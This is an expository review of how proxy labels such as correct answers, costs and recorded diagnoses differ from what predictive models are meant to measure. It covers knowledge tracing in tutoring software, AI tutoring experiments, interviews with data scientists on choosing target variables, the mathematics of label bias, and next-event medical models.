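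A model can rank higher at predicting students' answers by detecting something other than knowledge, and *Predicting Students' Future Success* gives engagement as an example. A student who has stopped trying will probably get the next answer wrong, whatever they know. A model that detects this will predict answers better than one that does not, even if both estimate ability equally well.

The order of the questions can have a similar effect. Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, found that when a student got a question on one skill wrong, DKT could raise its estimate of the student's chance of getting another question on that skill right. DKT had learned from its training data that a question on a second skill often came next, and that students who failed the first tended to fail the second. Its estimate for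 the first skill hardly affected its training score, because only the prediction for the question that came next was scored.

*Deep Trustworthy Knowledge Tracing* (2018) measured these errors on data from ASSISTments, an American mathematics platform. In the worst case, the estimate for a question fell by 0.56 after the student had answered that question correctly. The researchers then changed the training procedure, which removed these errors from the ASSISTments results without making the model worse at predicting the next answer. Comparing the models only on next-answer prediction would have given no reason to prefer the corrected one.

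These predictions also differ from BKT's estimates because they give the probability that the next answer will be correct, whereas BKT estimates the probability that the student knows the skill. In the example above, a student who knows the skill still slips 10 per cent of the time, so an accurate prediction would never exceed 0.90. If a developer applied the 0.95 cutoff to such predictions, no student would move on.

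*One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared six models on four sets of student records. On the ASSISTments data, DKT had an AUC of 0.750 and BKT had an AUC of 0.567. With a cutoff of 0.80, BKT would have let students move on in 89 per cent of cases and DKT in 11 per cent. Neither percentage shows how many students knew the skill. A developer who replaced BKT with DKT because of its higher AUC and kept the same cutoff would make most students practise far longer, without any evidence that they needed to.

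### Performance and learning

Psychologists who study memory would question the label even if a model predicted it perfectly. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and use in new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during or immediately after practice. Their review describes many experiments in which learning and performance moved in opposite directions.

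*The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning* (Rohrer and Taylor, 2007) reports an experiment in which students learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. One group practised four problems on one solid before moving on to the next, while the other practised the problems in a mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the second did far better on a test a week later. A likely reason is that the first group could keep reusing the same formula, while the second had to work out which formula each problem needed, as they did on the test. A program that ordered problems to get as many correct answers as possible during practice would therefore group them by solid, even though students learned less that way.

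Learning can continue after performance has stopped improving. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment in which people studied lists of words until they could recall every one. Some then studied for the same number of rounds again, and they remembered more than the others on tests up to 28 days later. Tutoring software that stops practice as soon as a student reaches the cutoff saves time, but the student may forget more. Meng and colleagues cite a randomised study on ALEKS, another mathematics platform, in which a stricter rule for when students could move on improved retention modestly.

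### Practising mathematics with GPT-4

Help during practice can make correct answers an even poorer measure of learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised problems and took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

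The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the help available during practice. Students in the control group had their notes and textbook. The "GPT Base" group used a simple chat interface to GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The "GPT Tutor" group used a version of GPT-4 that was given the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give students hints instead of answers.

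The table gives scores out of 100. For the two GPT groups, each score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect reported in the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score | Change from control in practice | Change from control on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 | | |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | +48% | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | +127% | No detectable change |

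A school that ranked these tools by practice scores would have put GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and the textbook last. On the exam, the students who had used GPT Base did worst, and those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had used only a textbook. The school would therefore have expected GPT Base to help students when it lowered their exam scores, and would have expected a very large benefit from GPT Tutor, which had almost no effect on them.

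Practice scores may still be useful for comparing students who work under the same conditions. Within the control group, students who solved more problems may well have learned more, but the experiment did not test this. The exam measured what students could do without help, but it took place in the same session as the practice, so it did not measure what they remembered weeks later.

The researchers concluded that GPT-4 harmed students mainly because they relied on it too heavily, rather than because it gave wrong answers. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 per cent of the time. But faulty reasoning on a practice problem, its most common kind of error, had little effect on how its users did on the matching exam problem. Newer models seldom make such mistakes in school mathematics, so practice scores could exaggerate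 learning even more today.

Asking the students would not have revealed the problem. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

### Later studies of unaided performance

AI tutoring can also improve unaided performance. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 770 students who took a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All of them could use the same chatbot, which was meant to hold back answers until a student had made a serious effort. The researchers randomly assigned students either to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, or to problems that an algorithm chose to suit their level. On a written exam without any devices, the second group scored about 0.15 standard deviations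 higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial shows only the benefit of choosing problems to suit each student.

The number of problems solved would not have shown this gain. Students had to solve each problem before continuing, and most did no more than the course required, so both groups completed almost the same number. The group that learned more spent more time and made more attempts, so a label that counts every failed attempt as ignorance could have made the better method look worse. Chung and colleagues rejected ordinary BKT for a similar reason. Beginners rarely get a program right on the first try, often because of a small syntax error, so BKT would have classified them as never mastering anything.

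Students can also get outside help that the software does not record. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied ALEKS before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. Some students take the ALEKS college placement test under supervision, and others take it unsupervised.

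Over eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to the graph problems, fell by 25 per cent among supervised students and rose by 85 per cent among unsupervised ones. If 60 per cent of students answered a question correctly at the start, these changes would bring that to about 53 per cent with supervision and 74 per cent without. The fall is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 44 per cent, and the researchers did not observe who used AI. But changes in the curriculum or the students would not easily explain why the results moved in opposite directions.

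In the BKT example, suppose that a chatbot lets students who do not know a skill answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, as often as students who know it. A correct answer is then no longer evidence of knowledge, and the estimate should stay at 0.4 until the learning step is applied. Software that still uses a guess rate of 0.2 will raise it to 0.75. ALEKS uses a different method, but Rismanchian and colleagues warn that it too may credit students with knowledge they lack.

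Other evidence is mixed. Rismanchian and colleagues cite three randomised experiments from 2026 in which AI help improved people's results in mathematics and reading but reduced their persistence and their results on later tasks without AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils who chatted with Google's LearnLM did at least as well on every measure of learning as those who chatted with human tutors. Expert tutors checked each LearnLM message before sending it, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that pupils use alone. A 2025 meta-analysis that recommended ChatGPT for schools and universities no longer counts as evidence because the journal retracted it in April 2026 over discrepancies in the analysis, as GovTech reported.

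### Hints, gaming and engagement

Students could get answers from tutoring software long before chatbots existed. Many programs offer a series of hints, the last of which gives the answer away. Researchers call it "gaming the system" when students click through the hints or try every option to get past a problem without working on it. To avoid labeling such answers correct, developers commonly count only the first attempt at each problem, and many count a request for a hint as a wrong answer. But when hint requests count as wrong answers, a student who reads one hint carefully and then solves the problem gets the same label as a student who clicks through all of them.

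Developers can also train a model to detect gaming itself, usually with examples that human observers have labelled. The observers have to infer gaming from behaviour that can be ambiguous. For example, a student who answers within two seconds may be guessing or may know the answer very well.

Students' conversations with a chatbot provide more information about their learning than correct answers alone. Chung and colleagues contrast a student who writes "Please tell me the answer" with one who asks what a variable in the code represents. They used a language model to rate the quality of each conversation from 1 to 10, and students with the adaptive sequence got higher ratings. These ratings are another proxy, so the exam was still needed to check whether these students had also learned more.

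Engagement is an attractive target because software records it constantly and companies want students to keep using their products, but engaged students do not necessarily learn more. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) grouped users of an app for an English test by their study behaviour, and the groups reflected users' engagement rather than their mastery.

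In the Taipei trial, extra time and attempts statistically accounted for nearly all of the gain on the exam. Chung and colleagues caution that they may not have caused the gain, since study time was not assigned at random. Students also spend longer on a problem when they are stuck or have left the room, so a program designed to maximise time could increase it without teaching anything.

A fall in study time is just as hard to interpret. On ALEKS, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. On the placement test, only unsupervised students became faster at word problems. If students had become more efficient, the supervised ones should have become faster too.

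### Checking practice data against tests

Developers can reply that no other measure of learning is available often enough, since an exam at the end of term comes too late to help a program choose the next problem. They can also check practice data against test results, as one team did with data from the early lessons of its reading software.

Scruggs and colleagues made such a check with 598 sixth graders who practised decimals and then took a 43-question test. They compared DKT, BKT and Performance Factors Analysis (PFA), a regression based on a student's past successes and failures. For BKT and PFA, they used both the final estimate for each skill and the average predicted chance of a correct answer across all practice problems. DKT has no overall estimate for a skill, so they used only the average. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the test scores.

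| Estimate from practice | Ordering decimals | Placing them on a number line | Completing a sequence | Adding decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| BKT, average | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| PFA, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PFA, average | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| DKT, average | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

Practice data can evidently predict test results quite well for some skills. Averaging usually mattered more than the choice of model, and the simple regression did about as well as the neural network once the researchers averaged its predictions. Averaging may have helped partly because, for three of the four skills, nearly all the final estimates were close to 0 or 1, although few students got every test question right or wrong. An average also reflects how much difficulty a student had during practice.

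Estimates can correlate highly with test results and still be too high or too low overall. Scruggs and colleagues cite early work by Corbett and others that found BKT overestimated the test results of students who had practised until the software judged they had mastered a skill. The overestimates were larger for students who had needed more extra practice. The study of decimals lasted only six days, so its test could not measure long-term retention.

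The sixth graders practised without hints, so their results may not apply to students who do homework with a chatbot open. To find out, a developer would need to compare practice data with a recent test taken under supervision. The ALEKS placement test already contains suitable questions, because about one in 30 is chosen at random, regardless of the software's estimate of what the student knows.

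## How data scientists choose target variables

Developers of tutoring software use correct answers as a label largely because the software already records them. To find out how people make such choices, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed eight data scientists in education and seven in health care, all of whom had built predictive models. They typically started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough. They rarely had the chance to define a construct first and then collect data to measure it.

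### The interviews

Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants first described a past project, including how their team had picked the target variable and how they knew it was the right one. They then worked through an invented project.

In the health care version, participants imagined a model that would help an emergency department decide whom to treat first by predicting "medical acuity", or how seriously ill a patient is. They could choose from five recorded outcomes: admission to hospital, admission to intensive care within 12 hours, a stay of 12 hours, a return to the emergency department within three days, and death in hospital. One participant objected to length of stay because patients may spend 12 hours in a crowded or understaffed department, however ill they are.

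The education version was about an early warning system for students in their second year of high school. Students counted as "academically at-risk" if they would not reach basic proficiency in subjects such as reading and mathematics. The available outcomes were dropping out, final-year grades of C− or below, suspension or expulsion, and course completion. None of these measures proficiency directly, so each was a proxy.

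In both versions, participants first judged the outcomes knowing only how common each one was. The interviewer then showed them how well models predicted each outcome and asked them to judge again.

The researchers recruited fifteen participants from their own professional networks, too few to show how common any practice is. Participants described their projects from memory and may have remembered their decisions as more orderly than they were. The researchers did not interview the doctors and teachers who worked on the same projects. The interviews took place between September and December 2023, so they may not reflect how teams work with newer AI tools.

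### Flexible validity and fixed performance

Participants weighed validity against four other criteria. For each criterion, the table gives an example of someone accepting a less valid approach to satisfy it.

| Criterion | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | How easily people can explain and maintain the model | An essay-scoring team gave up a model with several targets because it made the code less reliable |
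| Predictive performance | How closely predictions match the recorded outcomes | A diabetes researcher switched to a complication that was easier to predict |
| Portability | How easily other institutions can use the same target | A data scientist used coarse veterinary records so that the model would work in different clinics |
| Resource requirements | What the target costs in time, money and data | A developer of learning software made do with few test scores so that pupils would not lose lessons to more testing |

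Guerdan and colleagues found that participants were often flexible about validity but strict about performance. Several had fixed performance cutoffs, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue a project. The researchers suggest that performance is easier to enforce because it can be summarized in a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

Some flexibility about validity is reasonable. The developer of learning software accepted an imperfect measure for comparing versions of a lesson, but would have been stricter if universities had used it for admissions. But a team that sets a firm minimum for performance and none for validity risks choosing whichever target is easiest to predict. In Pierson and colleagues' study of knees, for example, radiologists' grades would have been a better target than patients' pain if performance were the only criterion.

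Participants thought about validity, though they rarely used the formal terms for it. One checked whether the share of patients with a disease code matched the known prevalence of the disease. Another printed essays and asked former teachers to explain why a marker had given each score.

### Five ways to find or repair a target

Guerdan and colleagues identify five strategies that participants used when they lacked a satisfactory target. The simplest is to reuse one from an earlier project, which the researchers call piggybacking. One participant working on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. Reusing a target saves time and makes results easier to compare, but the new team may copy a choice that does not suit its purpose.

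The essay-scoring team first used quadratic weighted kappa, the field's most prominent measure of performance. The model with the best agreement by that measure never gave the top mark of 6, and some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get it. The team then chose a measure that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of a perfect score.

Data scientists can also combine several outcomes, which Guerdan and colleagues call composing. One participant wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students. The participant used a regression to predict their grades from their admissions test scores, then used the difference between actual and predicted grades as the measure. A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 gets −0.5, which counts as a sign of poor work ethic. The participant later taught some of these students and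 noticed that those with low values were more willing to copy homework. The values also matched later dropout and graduation fairly closely. However, the difference includes everything else that separates grades from test scores, such as illness, a job after school or harder courses. These can also make a student more likely to drop out, so the match with graduation is weak evidence that the measure captures work ethic.

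Swapping means replacing one outcome with another. The diabetes researcher wanted to predict "health complications" and began with cardiovascular disease, the usual choice in the literature. That was hard to predict from the available blood and urine markers, so the researcher switched to kidney function, which was more closely related to them. But some of those markers were closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so the model may have done well partly by restating its inputs. *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma* reproduces PROBAST, a checklist for judging prediction studies, which includes a question about whether the researchers kept predictors out of the outcome's definition. The diabetes researcher accepted the weakness because the project was meant to demonstrate a new prediction method, but said the weakness would matter more in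 a clinic.

Changing the target variable can also improve validity. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced costs with chronic conditions to measure health need more closely, whereas the diabetes researcher changed targets to get better predictions.

Bridging helps when a trusted measure exists for only a few people. A developer of learning software wanted to know whether new content helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team trained a neural network to predict those scores from what pupils did in an early lesson, checked the predictions against the available scores, and used them for pupils without scores. The new content appeared to help the pupils the network identified as weak readers. This method works only if the early lesson predicts reading ability as well in schools without test scores as in schools with them.

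Refining keeps the outcome but adjusts its definition. Human medicine has standard disease codes, but the participant with the veterinary records had to work out which records showed that a dog had diabetes. A vet read the clinical notes to find animals that the current rules had misclassified, and the data scientist added or changed a rule, for example one about white blood cell counts. They repeated this 20 to 30 times and stopped at an error rate of about 10 per cent, which they considered acceptable. Whether that is good enough depends on where the errors occur. If most of them came from clinics that write short notes, the model would learn to miss disease in those clinics.

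### The abandoned celiac disease project

One participant, a data scientist in health care, was building a model to find patients in a general clinic who were at risk of celiac disease, in which gluten damages the gut. The label was the result of a celiac test, and an early version of the model predicted it with good accuracy. The project had strong support in the organisation. The participant then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked sick, while the clinic planned to use the model on everyone.

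The accuracy figures could not reflect this problem because the patients held out for evaluation also had test results, so they too had looked sick to a doctor. A model can be good at separating celiac disease from other illnesses among such patients and still be poor at finding it among people who seem healthy. The team looked for a solution, found none and dropped the project.

The data scientist later came across case-control methods from biostatistics, which compare known cases with people who do not have the disease. Guerdan and colleagues consider these methods well suited to the project. In *A machine learning tool for early identification of celiac disease autoimmunity*, Dreyfuss, Getz and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with records from a large Israeli health organisation. They trained models on 677 people with very high levels of celiac antibodies and 176,293 controls who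 had no recorded diagnosis or positive test. The best model reached an AUC of 0.86 on other patients, using data from about a year before the first sign of the disease in their records. Using data from that early made it less likely that the model was picking up a doctor's suspicion.

This design includes people who seem healthy, but it counts untested people as free of the disease. Dreyfuss and colleagues acknowledge that some controls may have had undiagnosed celiac disease, and cite estimates that over 1 per cent of people have it and that most adults with it are undiagnosed. If at least 0.5 per cent of the controls had it, that would be about 880 people or more, compared with 677 known cases. The AUC also measures how well the model finds cases that doctors eventually diagnosed. It could be lower for cases that doctors never diagnose, where a screening tool would be most useful.

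### From good customers to credit scores

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a team that changed its target variable during a project. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American company for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary of the company sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

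| What the team considered predicting | Why it moved on |
|---|---|
| The quality of a lead | Staff disagreed about what quality meant |
| Whether a particular dealer would finance the person | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| The person's credit score | The company had scores for only about 10 per cent of leads, in ranges that overlapped |
| Whether the score was above 500 | The best model was only slightly better than a coin flip |

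The cutoff of 500 came from market analysis and word of mouth, which suggested that people above it were much more likely to get a loan. It simplified the problem of overlapping ranges, but many people were in a range such as 476 to 525, which put them on either side of the cutoff. The team considered buying more data from a credit bureau but could not tell whether the data would help without buying them first. The company eventually halted the project.

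Passi and Barocas call the result a chain of proxies, in which a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision and the decision stood in for quality. The two proxies would also have affected borrowers differently. A model of dealers' decisions could have found a possible lender for most people, but would have repeated any bias in those decisions. A cutoff of 500 might have led dealers to consider people they had previously overlooked, but would have excluded everyone below 500, even if some dealers had lent to such people before. The team did not explicitly debate which was fairer. Practical matters, such as which data existed and the cost of getting more, influenced its choices much more.

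The car loan project ended because of poor accuracy, while the celiac project had good accuracy and ended because one person noticed a problem. If the credit score model had predicted well, the company would have had little reason to reconsider what a good lead was.

### Should teams plan the target first?

The traditional advice is to begin with the construct. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state the assumptions that connect the construct to the recorded data, and to test those assumptions before using the measurements. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) treats the choice of target as a separate decision and calls for protocols to assess its validity.

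Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose that researchers publicly record their target, features and measure of success before they train a model. Otherwise, a researcher who wants to show that teenage depression is predictable could try a dozen survey questions and report only the one the model predicts best, which would exaggerate how predictable depression is. Even with the same data, results can depend heavily on how the target is defined. In an earlier study they describe, a model could predict with nearly 100 per cent accuracy whether a social media post would be shared at least ten times. Few posts are shared that often, so predicting "no" every time would also be very accurate. When the target was the number of shares, a model explained only about 35 per cent of the variation.

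Hofman and colleagues tried their form with six doctoral students, who had to predict depression from a survey of American teenagers. Two students chose a question about general happiness as their target variable, which had far fewer missing answers than the other questions. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to their choices before training. Even after using the form, half of the students described responses to a disappointing result that would have involved going back to the test data.

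Guerdan and colleagues argue that requiring such a plan is "akin to blindfolding the bricoleur". The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss used *bricoleur* to mean someone who makes things from whatever is at hand. Data scientists can seldom collect new data, and they often discover a target's problems only by working with it. The developer of learning software said that with unlimited data the team would have used test scores for everyone. Guerdan and colleagues therefore want to support improvised work instead of replacing it. For example, a team could set a minimum standard for each criterion at the start but remain free to change the target. This would guard against what they call standard erosion, in which a team gradually accepts less validity to gain performance or simplicity. They saw signs of it in several projects.

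The two proposals overlap. Hofman and colleagues let researchers change their plan after training, as long as they report the changes before the final test. Setting a minimum standard is also a form of planning, and a team can hardly set one for validity without first saying what the target should measure. However, a team can know exactly what it wants to predict and still lack the data to do it, as the celiac team did. Neither study compared the targets of teams that planned with those of teams that improvised, so there is no direct evidence on which approach produces more valid targets.

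Software can make it easier to reconsider a target early. In *Tempo*, Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital that found only after deployment that its sepsis alerts mostly flagged patients staff were already monitoring or treating. The developers then switched to predicting future sepsis, but the new alerts changed patients' care even less, perhaps because the patients were still stable and staff had no agreed response.

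Tempo lets a data scientist quickly build models for several targets, such as readmission within 30, 60 or 90 days, and examine them with doctors before the team commits to one. It also shows a warning when a model with only five features performs at least 95 per cent as well as the full model. The warning could have drawn attention to the diabetes researcher's kidney outcome, if a few markers nearly determined it. It would not have exposed the flaw in the celiac project, which the data scientist could find only by asking why some patients had test results and others did not.

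## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Hospital bills, sepsis codes and pupils' practice answers are very different labels, but for many such labels, one equation describes how the label differs from what its users want to know. Let Y* be 1 if a person is in the state that matters, such as being seriously ill, and 0 if not. Let Y be the recorded label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same two symbols to separate the outcome that decision-makers care about from the proxy that a model predicts.

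The false-positive rate a is the chance that the label is 1 for someone whose true state is 0. The false-negative rate b is the chance that the label is 0 for someone whose true state is 1. If these rates do not depend on the features x, then

P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − b) P(Y* = 1 | x) + a (1 − P(Y* = 1 | x))

= a + (1 − a − b) P(Y* = 1 | x)

The first term in the first line covers the true cases that reach the records, and the second covers the false ones. A model trained on plenty of data estimates the left-hand side, but its users want P(Y* = 1 | x).

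Bayesian Knowledge Tracing uses this equation, with the chance of a guess as a and the chance of a slip as b. In the earlier example, those chances were 0.2 and 0.1, so a student with a 0.4 chance of knowing a skill answers correctly with probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.48. The equation also fits the invented cardiac arrest example. If 20 in 100 patients would wake and the records show only four recoveries, a is 0 and b is 0.8.

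### Equal error rates preserve the ranking

Suppose a and b are the same for everyone. If a + b is below 1, the factor (1 − a − b) is positive, so people with a higher true risk have a higher probability of the label. For example, if a is 0.05 and b is 0.25, a true risk of 0.2 becomes a score of 0.19, and a true risk of 0.6 becomes 0.47. A hospital with a fixed number of places would pick the same patients by score as by true risk.

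The scores are still wrong as probabilities. A doctor who treats everyone with a better than even chance of being ill would not treat the patient with a score of 0.47, whose true risk is 0.6. Such errors matter little for a tutoring scheme with 100 places, but a great deal for a forecast that doctors compare with a fixed threshold of 1 per cent. The errors also reduce the differences between scores, so developers need more records to tell people apart.

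If a + b equals 1, the label carries no information, because everyone has the same chance of receiving it. This happened in the earlier example of students who practised with a chatbot, where a was 0.9 and b was 0.1. If a + b is greater than 1, the ranking reverses.

### Different error rates change the ranking

The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ between people. Suppose nobody is wrongly diagnosed, so a is 0, but doctors miss 10 per cent of true cases in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

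| True risk | Score in group A (b = 0.1) | Score in group B (b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

A group B patient with a true risk of 0.5 gets a score of 0.30, the same as a group A patient whose true risk is 0.33. If the hospital offers extra care to everyone with a score of at least 0.45, group A patients qualify at a true risk of 0.5 and group B patients only at 0.75. The ranking within each group is still correct, so an analyst who checked each group separately would find nothing wrong.

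False positives can instead raise scores. Suppose schools wrongly expel 10 per cent of the pupils in one group who would otherwise have no bad outcome, and none in another group. If b is 0 in both groups, a pupil with a true risk of 0.20 gets a score of 0.28 in the first group and 0.20 in the second.

### Why checks against the label miss the error

A score of 0.30 is consistent with many combinations of true risk and missed cases. The true risk could be 0.30 with no missed cases, 0.50 with 40 per cent missed, or 0.60 with half missed. All three produce the same features and labels in the same proportions, so an analyst cannot tell from those data which one is real.

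In the table above, 0.45 and 0.30 are the best possible predictions of the label for people with a true risk of 0.5. If a developer learned the true risk and raised both scores to 0.50, the model would predict the recorded labels less accurately.

The model is also calibrated for the recorded diagnosis in both groups. Among patients with a score of 0.30, 30 per cent in each group have the recorded diagnosis, but 33 per cent of those in group A and 50 per cent of those in group B are ill. The health care algorithm was similarly calibrated for costs.

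Other fairness measures compare error rates, such as the share of recorded cases in each group that the model selects. These may well show a gap, because the model gives group B lower scores. But the same gap would appear if group B were healthier, as it appears to be in the records. These measures can therefore give reason to suspect the label, but they do not show whether it is at fault.

More data does not help either. With 20 patients from group B whose true risk is 0.5, an analyst would estimate the score with a margin of error of about 0.20. Increasing the sample to 20,000 shrinks the margin to less than 0.01, but the estimate settles on 0.30 instead of the true 0.5.

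Guerdan and colleagues therefore divide the work into two steps. Developers first make a measurement model, which states how the label Y relates to the true outcome Y*, and then train a prediction model. Tests on held-out data can check only the prediction model. Developers who skip the first step and use the label as it stands are still using a measurement model, one that assumes Y equals Y*. Without data on Y*, they can only support that assumption with indirect evidence or use a sensitivity analysis to see how large an error would change their conclusions.

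A second label can help if its errors differ from those of the first. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared labels using a measure based on how well a model can learn from each group's data. Black and White patients at high risk differed significantly on this measure when the label was total cost, but not when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

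Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested how much harm group-specific errors do compared with a shortage of data. They used seven datasets popular in fairness research, including chest X-rays and images of skin conditions. In some runs they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, which corresponds to raising b for that group alone. In others they removed some or all of the group's members from the training data. They left the test data unchanged.

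Researchers who added errors to the labels in existing datasets concluded that their field overemphasises the shortage of data and that label bias can do much more damage. Collecting more records from a neglected group is a common remedy, but it may achieve little if the new records contain the same errors. The experiments had to treat the datasets' original labels as correct, so they measured only the effect of the added errors.

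### When an extra feature makes decisions worse

In the example of groups A and B, the ranking is wrong only because the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose the groups are equally large at every level of risk and no feature reveals who belongs to which. Everyone with a true risk of 0.5 then gets a score of 0.375, halfway between 0.45 and 0.30, and the ranking across all patients is correct. If a developer adds a feature that reveals the group, such as distance from the hospital, the scores separate again, which improves the fit to the label but makes the decisions worse.

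Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a general result of this kind. The "kitchen sink" approach is to give a model every available feature, on the assumption that useless ones do no harm. Let S = E[Y | X] be the prediction from a simple model with features X, and let C = E[Y | X, Z] be the prediction from a complex model that also has the feature Z. The researchers compared the average squared errors of the two models on the true outcome:

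E[(C − Y*)²] − E[(S − Y*)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(C, Y* | X)]

The difference between the two variance terms is the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative. The covariance measures whether the complex model's predictions rise and fall with the true outcome among people with the same X. If the covariance is zero or negative, the complex model predicts the true outcome worse than the simple model whenever their predictions differ. It can also do worse if the covariance is positive but small.

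For the patients with a true risk of 0.5, the covariance is zero because group membership is unrelated to their illness. Adding group membership as a predictor reduces the average squared error on the label by about 0.0056 and increases the error on the true outcome by the same amount.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also derived a simpler rule for a single feature with a linear effect on the prediction. Developers should leave the feature out if, among otherwise similar people, it is correlated with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions. The main example is arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again.

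The same can happen with medical records. Suppose that two patients each have three recorded diagnoses, but one sees a doctor every month and the other lives far from the clinic and goes once a year. Three diagnoses from so few visits suggest that the distant patient has other illnesses that nobody has found. That patient is probably sicker, yet will probably have fewer new diagnoses next year. Distance then predicts more illness but fewer recorded diagnoses, so the rule excludes it as a predictor.

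To test the idea on health care, the researchers used an artificial dataset released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which had statistical relationships similar to those in the hospital's records but protected patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict the next year's costs. The complex model used 150 features, including past costs, race, sex and age, while the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. However many patients the programme could take, the simple model selected more people who would have at least three chronic conditions in the following year, and more Black patients.

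The simple model had an advantage in this comparison because its features described current health and the researchers judged it by recorded health a year later. They also removed 22 features together, so the result does not show which of them caused the harm. A hospital with records of chronic conditions could instead use them as the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

If the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, adding features will generally improve predictions of both, so the result does not mean that models with fewer features are generally better. Developers usually cannot apply the rule from their records alone, because it depends on how a feature relates to an outcome they cannot observe. The researchers illustrated this with 25,918 felony cases, using real arrests and simulated offences. Leaving out information about location made the model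 better under some assumptions about crime in heavily policed areas and worse under others.

### Models that predict the next recorded event

Some recent medical models treat a patient's history as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words, and learn to predict the next event in the records. This avoids the risk that a developer chooses a single bad target, but every diagnosis or visit in the training data acts as a label, with whatever errors it contains.

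*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts 1,256 diagnoses and death. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large long-term health study. Its average AUC for the next event was about 0.76, and its predicted rates closely matched the number of recorded cases.

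The Biobank combines participants' own reports with records from family doctors, hospitals and registries, but some sources are missing for some people and periods, which removes many diagnoses at once. Shmatko and colleagues found that the model's predictions reflected these gaps. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rates were on average ten times higher for people who already had other hospital records. For septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood that hospitals record in 93 per cent of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher for people with any other hospital data.

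Part of this difference is probably real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But the researchers attribute some of the associations to the incomplete data. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but the Biobank received hospital records for only one of them. Delphi-2M would predict a lower rate of septicaemia for the other person. That prediction would look accurate even if the person developed septicaemia, because the hospital's diagnosis would probably be missing too.

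Most participants joined the study between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data also contain no deaths at younger ages and underrepresent people who died of an aggressive cancer before they could join. This affects the model's estimates of mortality and of diseases that are often fatal.

Shmatko and colleagues also tested Delphi-2M on 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it. The average AUC was 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 in a comparable British test, so much of what the model learned holds outside the Biobank. But the Danish diagnoses came from hospital records, so an illness that never led to a hospital diagnosis would usually count as absent there too. The researchers also warn against treating the patterns as causes that doctors could act on.

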